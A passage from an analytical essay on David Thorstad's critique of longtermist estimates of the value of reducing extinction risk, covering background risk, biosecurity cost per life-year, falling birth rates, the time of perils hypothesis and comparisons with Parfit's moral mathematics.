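They estimated *N* in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, where the median answer gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The second started from the risk of a pandemic caused by research on dangerous pathogens, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. With the survey's 2%, a life-year costs $250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or 12.5 cents.

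Thorstad objects that preventing a biological catastrophe does not guarantee humanity a million years, since something else may cause extinction first. Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *r* the total risk, and suppose that both stay constant. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so the expected number of future life-years over 10,000 centuries is

10^12 × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)^2 + … + (1 − *r*)^10,000] ≈ 10^12 × (1/*r* − 1).

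The approximation works at the levels of risk he considers because the last terms are negligible. An intervention that removes 1% of the biological risk in every century lowers the total risk from *r* to *r* − 0.01*b*. It therefore adds

10^12 × [1/(*r* − 0.01*b*) − 1/*r*] = 10^12 × 0.01*b* / (*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)) life-years.

With *b* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.2, the result is about 5 billion life-years, compared with 2 trillion in the original model. The cost rises from 12.5 cents to $50 per life-year.

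Thorstad then supposes that the money lowers the risk only in this century. The intervention adds 0.01*b*, or 0.0002, to the chance of surviving the century, and at a constant risk *r* of 20% per century, survival is worth 1/*r*, or five, centuries of life. The gain becomes 10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r*, or a billion life-years, at a cost of $250 each.

Thorstad says this step applies his first correction again, because he takes Millett and Snyder-Beattie to assume a cut in biological risk in every century. But their $250 billion buys protection for one century, and their *N* is the number of catastrophes in one century. So their 12.5 cents should be compared with $250, and the whole difference comes from background risk.

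The result depends heavily on high risk persisting. At *r* = 0.01, the version with a cut in every century changes almost nothing, because 1/*r*^2 is then 10,000, exactly the number of centuries in the original model. If only this century's risk falls, the cost still rises a hundredfold. The costs per life-year are as follows:

| Basis for the biological risk | Original model | Total risk 20%, cut in every century | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
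|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The survey row differs from the one in Thorstad's table. He copied the lowest estimate of biological risk as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, so his upper figures of $200 and $1,000 are ten times too low. In the last column, the biological risk cannot exceed the total risk of 1%, so the lowest possible cost is $25, not $13 as he has it.

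Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The survey row is the natural one for someone who thinks the total risk is near 20%, because the same conference survey gave a median of 19% for extinction from all causes. The other two rows would imply that biology contributes almost nothing to that total. With the survey's 2% figure, biosecurity costs two and a half times the benchmark, which is close to a tie given how rough the inputs are. The original model made biosecurity 800 times cheaper than the benchmark.

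Biosecurity spending is still a good use of public money, since many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for an extra year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reached a similar verdict when they applied a 5% annual discount rate, which largely ignores distant generations. Their survey model then gave a cost of between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year. The second correction removes the astronomical value of biosecurity for anyone who expects high risk to continue, but the spending can still be justified by ordinary cost-effectiveness.

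The one-century formula reduces Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives even more. With a billion people and a constant 20% risk in each century, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is worth 10^9 × 10^-8 / 0.2 = 50 lives.

A reduction in risk of a fixed size is worth less when the rest of the future is more dangerous. People who argue that humanity faces great danger may therefore be weakening their own case for reducing the risk of extinction, although they are commonly assumed to have the most reason to care about it. Ord agreed, and noted that he had made much the same point in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He was more interested in a footnote in which Thorstad objects to estimating *N* and *L* separately when futures with more catastrophes contain fewer people.

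### How many people there will be

Thorstad's third correction concerns the number of people alive in each century. Longtermists usually estimate future population by multiplying a region's carrying capacity, the largest population it could support, by how long people might live there. MacAskill's figure for the Earth is ten billion people per century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10^16 lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates run from 10^14 lives on Earth to 10^36 across the Milky Way. Background risk already shrinks these numbers. A risk of 20% per century cuts the Milky Way figure to 4 × 10^25, only four centuries' worth of people. Thorstad also doubts that populations would stay near capacity.

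Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, followed the United Nations' central population projection to 2100, then assumed that fertility everywhere would settle at a low level already common today. At 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Any rate between 1.0 and 1.8 gives roughly 20 to 30 billion future births.

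The total varies so little because all these rates are below the 2.05 or so that a population needs to replace itself. At 1.66, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, so the sum of all future generations is finite, just as the sum over centuries is finite when risk is constant. Annual births, now around 140 million, would fall below 10 million by 2445. This projection would need only three of the stick figures MacAskill used to illustrate the future, each standing for ten billion people, while his own estimate would need five million.

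Thorstad considers two reasons why birth rates might recover. The first is that groups with many children could make up a growing share of the population. He answers that fertility is falling in these groups too, that children often don't adopt their parents' norms, and that the process would take many centuries. Geruso and Spears tracked sixteen groups in India, divided by religion, region and education, and found fertility falling in all of them. They also cite a simulation in which a small high-fertility group needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. The delay matters less than the other two answers, because seven centuries is very little in a future of a million years, provided that humanity survives the decline and some group keeps its birth rate high.

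The second possibility is that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. Geruso and Spears allow that artificial wombs or robot nannies might do more, but are not confident that these will arrive before the number of scientists and engineers shrinks. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his calculations, though he accepts that they could be much more likely than humans to fill the available space, especially if someone programmed them to value expansion.

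Geruso and Spears want longtermists to treat depopulation as a threat in its own right, because a small population might not survive a disaster that a large one could. They do not conclude that preventing extinction matters less, and they call it silly to follow their curve down to the last couple. They also cite a forecast in which global fertility has a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300. The remaining 10% chance greatly affects the expected value. On the very generous assumption that it led to MacAskill's full five million stick figures, the expected number would be about 500,000, a tenth of his estimate, even though the most likely number would still be three.

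Ord defends carrying capacity on similar grounds. He accepts that it is probably a poor guide to population in many situations, but thinks it is probably better than extending current trends for millions of years. He says longtermists could add scenarios of permanent collapse to their estimates without changing the expected value much. Thorstad had anticipated part of this, arguing that rejecting the most pessimistic projection need not mean assuming full capacity, and that losing even a few orders of magnitude matters when other corrections also apply. That is fair, but it makes the third correction much weaker than the fall from five million figures to three suggests.

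Ord also suggests a different criticism, that the estimates may be roughly right as averages but perhaps people should not rely on averages that depend so heavily on unlikely futures. This criticism would bring back the dispute about tiny chances, which Thorstad had set out to avoid.

### Settling the stars

Thorstad also tests his point on a model that is much more optimistic about population. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compared two ways of spending a million dollars. One is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life now. The other slightly raises the chance, by an amount *p*, that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people spread out from the Earth in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the second option is

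*p* × ∫ (*v*_E + *v*_S × *n*(*st*)) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *v*_E and *v*_S are the yearly value of life on Earth and around each settled star, *s* is the speed of expansion, *n*(*st*) is the number of stars within the distance travelled by time *t*, and *r* is now the risk of extinction per year. The second option has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135, or 1.34% per century. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney places that figure towards the high end of plausible values, so he takes the result as support for longtermism, though not as proof.

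Thorstad changes only the speed of expansion. Settlers who find plenty of land and resources have little reason to leave, so he assumes that a colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough to send people to the next star, five light-years away. Humanity then spreads at 0.005 times the speed of light, and the break-even risk falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145% per century.

The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so the value from them is roughly proportional to *s*^3/*r*^4. Dividing the speed by 20 therefore divides the break-even risk by about 20^(3/4), or 9.5. The lower speed changes the verdict only for people who put the long-run risk between 0.145% and 1.34% per century. Tarsney's case for the second option already failed if the risk stays at 20%, and it still holds if the risk falls to almost nothing.

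### Catastrophes without recovery

In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a book chapter published in August 2025, Alexandrie and Eden argue that the usual case for putting extinction prevention first assumes that population would partly recover after a smaller catastrophe. If a war killed half of humanity and numbers returned to their old path within a few centuries, nearly all the future lives would still happen. If birth and death rates instead continued as before, every later generation would be half the size it would have been without the war, and the war would prevent half as many future lives as extinction would.

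The same reasoning applies to Parfit's two nuclear wars. If the population never recovered, the war that kills 99% of people would also destroy 99% of future lives. The difference between peace and that war would then be greater than the difference between that war and extinction, the reverse of Parfit's view, at least for someone who only counts lives. Alexandrie and Eden find that in standard population models some other interventions are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This challenges the priority of preventing extinction even if the future is very large, because permanently losing 1% of a vast population is also a vast loss.

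## Replies since 2023, and how far the parallel with Parfit holds

Thorstad's lowest figures depend on risk staying high century after century. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had a standard answer. The main answer is that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high, and even a modest chance of lasting safety keeps the expected value of preventing extinction very large.

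### A modest chance of lasting safety

In his 2023 comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord accepted that humanity can last a billion years only if its extinction risk averages about one in a billion per year. But he thought that such low risks do occur, because the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, belongs to a lineage that has survived for 500 million years. In his view, Bostrom needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity's risk will fall that far. Ord himself put the chance much higher.

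He made a similar point about biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. The nautilus has lasted 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long would by itself add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, which is more than they assumed.

The nautilus is weak evidence, though, because it is a rare survivor among many lineages and its record only concerns natural hazards. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*) quotes Ord's estimates for the next century of one in 10,000 for natural existential risk and one in six for all existential risk. Natural risk at that rate would, on average, end humanity after a million years, a thousandth of Bostrom's billion years. Lasting safety would therefore require protection from nature as well as from dangerous technology.

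*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), puts numbers on the reply. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring its risk close to zero and, after escaping one catastrophe, only a 10% chance that it would avoid all the others before it does. Preventing the first catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if it guaranteed a safe future. A factor of 100 hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 lives, an estimate taken from Bostrom. The post treats falling birth rates in the same way, since a 1% chance that people will fill the available space reduces the value by only another factor of 100.

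One commenter, mhendric, thought this might be right but said it changes the argument. Longtermists used to need only the claim that dangerous technology threatens a large future. Now they must also claim that the same technology, used well, would remove nearly all other risks. The commenter expected many people, including funders, to find this less attractive, and complained that hardly any serious cost-effectiveness model includes such complications. An unattractive assumption can still be true, but the complaint about models is fair, because both of the blogger's 10% figures are guesses.

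Another commenter, Arepo, objected to the blogger's further claim that reducing existential risk has infinite expected value. Arepo argued that if a small chance of infinite value makes one option infinitely good, it makes every option infinitely good, because the same chance remains whatever one does. In everyday life, larger prizes are commonly less likely, and Arepo also saw no reason why this pattern should stop when the prize is astronomical.

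*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, argues that the chance of lasting safety is more than tiny. Some dangers may come only once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive, they may not face the same danger every century. The author puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

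In a comment on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell complained that Thorstad and other academic critics of longtermism do not adequately consider model uncertainty (doubt about which model of the risk is correct). He preferred Tarsney's paper, which allows for uncertainty about the long-run risk.

Two estimates in the post show why this matters. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first gives only 0.4%, because it leaves out the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

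Thorstad discusses model uncertainty in the working paper but draws a different lesson from it. He argues that if earlier estimates left out three important factors, they have probably left out others too, so people may have little idea what reducing existential risk is worth. That is a good reason to trust every estimate less, including his own, but it doesn't make the chance of lasting safety negligible.

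### What the chance is worth

A simple sum, which none of these writers gives, shows how much the reply can achieve. Let *d* be the amount by which an action lowers the risk of extinction this century. Let *q* be the chance that humanity, if it survives this century, goes on to reach lasting safety. A safe future contains *N* lives. In a future that stays dangerous, *n* people live in each century and the risk per century is *r*. The action is then worth roughly

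*d* × (*q* × *N* + (1 − *q*) × *n*/*r*) lives.

With Bostrom's *d* = 10^-8, *N* = 10^16 and *n* = 10^9, and a continuing risk of 20%, the results are as follows:

| Chance of lasting safety | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One in a million | 150 |
| 1% | about 1 million |
| 10% | about 10 million |
| Certain | 100 million |

Ord's one in a million is therefore far too low to support Bostrom's figure for a future on Earth. Bentham's Bulldog assumes 10% times 10% and correctly says that this reduces the number of lives by a factor of 100, which leaves a million.

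Whether that is enough depends on what the action costs. On the conference survey's 2% estimate of biological risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion lowers this century's risk by 0.02 percentage points. Thorstad's corrections raised the cost to $250 per life-year. The same calculation, with life-years in place of lives, brings it down to about $12 if humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a million years. A chance of about one in 1,300 is enough to match the $100 benchmark from global health. On the lower estimates of biological risk from past wars and attacks, that chance would have to be between 18% and 50% to match the benchmark. The reply is therefore very strong for people who accept the survey, but much weaker for people who think biology poses little risk of extinction.

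A larger *N* can make up for almost any reduction in *q*. Bentham's Bulldog assumes a one in 10,000 chance that the figure of 10^52 lives is right, and concludes that lowering the risk by 10^-20 would add 10^28 lives in expectation. But the chance that such an action would secure that future is only 10^-24, so the enormous total comes from an outcome that will almost certainly not happen.

### Will the danger pass?

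Ord said that assuming risk stays high would be more contentious than assuming it falls. Another commenter asked him why, and called this the main point of disagreement. The value of *q* depends heavily on how long the risk stays high. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

*High risk, low reward* works out what this means for someone who lowers this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The table gives the value of doing so, measured in centuries of human life at its present value:

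| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but it belongs to 0.01%.) Even if the later risk were low enough for humanity to expect another billion years, the value would be less than four centuries if the danger lasted fifty centuries, compared with about 160,000 centuries if it lasted only two. The time of perils hypothesis therefore requires risk to fall both soon and very far.

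Thorstad doubts that existential risk will soon fall. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. They need some reason to expect that humanity will soon learn to control it, and he examines three.

Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, acquiring collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that this is too vague, and that the specific reforms available are too weak. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its government would look after twenty times as many people, but the risk has to fall by several orders of magnitude. This comparison probably understates the value of unity, because a united world might also stop the wars and arms races that create some of the risk.

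Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model from 2020 offers a more precise reason. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and safety matters more. Under certain conditions, a society that allocates its resources optimally moves enough labour and research into safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main objection is that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Research on safety can also be dangerous. Ord himself opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people might be more likely to steer one towards the Earth than away from it. And real societies may spend far less on safety than is optimal in the model, since each country would prefer others to pay.

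The third reason is that people may settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Arepo thinks this argument is stronger than the one from AI, because a civilisation spread across several stars would be very hard to destroy. Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But a Martian colony would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, and spreading across many light years will take millennia. On the figures in the table, most of the value of acting today will be gone by then.

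The paper leaves out a fourth argument, that a sufficiently advanced AI would manage every other risk for us. Thorstad answered it in October 2025, in an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety. He said that anyone who expects AI to gain such powers has to explain how, and that the usual explanation is a "singularity", in which AI improves at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human abilities. He had already written a paper against that idea. But by his own table, safety that arrives within five centuries can still be very valuable, so AI could improve gradually, provided it became capable enough to control the other dangers and remained safe itself for as long as the future is supposed to last.

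In the same interview, Thorstad said that he thinks existential risk is much lower than longtermists claim. If he is right, humanity could have a long future. That does not necessarily make prevention valuable, because there is also less risk to remove. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, with constant risk and equally valuable centuries, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is always worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. If a century's value instead grows with the square of its distance in the future, the same relative reduction is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20%, but five million at 0.02%. A longtermist who shares Thorstad's optimism about risk could therefore argue for prevention without the time of perils hypothesis, but would need to defend the assumption that later centuries are far more valuable.

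### Moral mathematics and forecasts

Ord's comments on Thorstad began by objecting to the title, which he took to be an obvious allusion to Parfit. Parfit had corrected mathematics that is part of ordinary moral thinking, such as the share-of-the-total view. Thorstad accepts the moral mathematics, an expected value calculation over everyone's well-being, and disputes empirical assumptions about risk and population. Ord found the framing distracting, and a little insulting to colleagues who had made different assumptions. The working paper's bibliography does not list *Reasons and Persons*, although *High risk, low reward* opens with Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars.

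The objection is largely right. Parfit's fifth rescuer can know every fact about the miners and still make the wrong choice, because he has the wrong view of what his contribution is worth. Someone who expects people to fill the galaxy has made a forecast, and only evidence about people and technology can show that it is too high. Even the dispute about background risk depends on a forecast, since we can't infer the risk in 2500 from a 19% risk of extinction by 2100.

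One of Thorstad's points does concern the mathematics. In a footnote, he discusses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's separate estimates of the number of biological extinctions and the size of the future. Suppose that two futures are equally likely. In the dangerous one, the risk of a biological extinction is 2% per century and humanity can otherwise expect five more centuries. In the safe one, the risk is 0.02% per century and humanity can otherwise expect 10,000 more. Multiplying the average risk by the average length gives an expected loss of about 50 centuries. Calculating the loss in each future and then averaging gives about one. The larger figure is wrong whatever one believes about the future. Multiplying the averages is a statistical mistake, however, while Parfit's five mistakes concern which effects matter morally and how much.

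Parfit's and Thorstad's arguments have more in common than their lists of mistakes do. Parfit's reactor case and Thorstad's first correction use the same formula for repeated risks, but the practical results are opposite. An engineer can redesign a component once and make it safer on every later day, so repetition makes the repair more valuable. People today can mostly reduce risk only in their own century, so repetition makes it likely that some later catastrophe will undo what they achieved.

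Thorstad's problem of coordination between generations resembles Parfit's discussion of sets of acts. If later generations each run a 20% risk, a generation that brings humanity safely through its own century secures about five centuries of life. If they keep the risk close enough to zero, the same caution secures ten million centuries. As with Parfit's two surgeons, the value of what one generation does depends on what the others do. Parfit's later advice to the surgeons also applies here, since there can be good reason to aim for the best outcome even when it is uncertain whether the others will do their part. In the sum above, *q* can stand for the chance that later generations will be careful.

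But the surgeons share an aim and could have agreed on a plan, whereas people today cannot bargain with people who do not yet exist. Later generations may also care more about their own comfort than about the distant future. Thorstad asks how far one generation may go in binding later ones, who had no say in the arrangement, a question the surgeons' case does not raise.

The main reply to Thorstad also relies on Parfit's rule that no chance should be ignored when the stakes are very high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a 5 or 10% chance of lasting survival means longtermists need not appeal to tiny probabilities. That is true of the chance that humanity becomes safe, but the chance that a particular effort makes the difference is much smaller. For the $250 billion biosecurity programme, with a 1% chance of lasting safety, the chance of making the difference is about two in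 a million. That is 200 times the chance that Parfit gives his voter, but anyone who ignores chances below one in 100,000 would still dismiss it.

The figures of Bentham's Bulldog imply a chance of 10^-24, which is much harder to accept, and at that point the dispute is again about fanaticism. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he did not know where he stood on fanaticism. He thought very small probabilities should get less weight, but that it was hard to say how without creating other problems.
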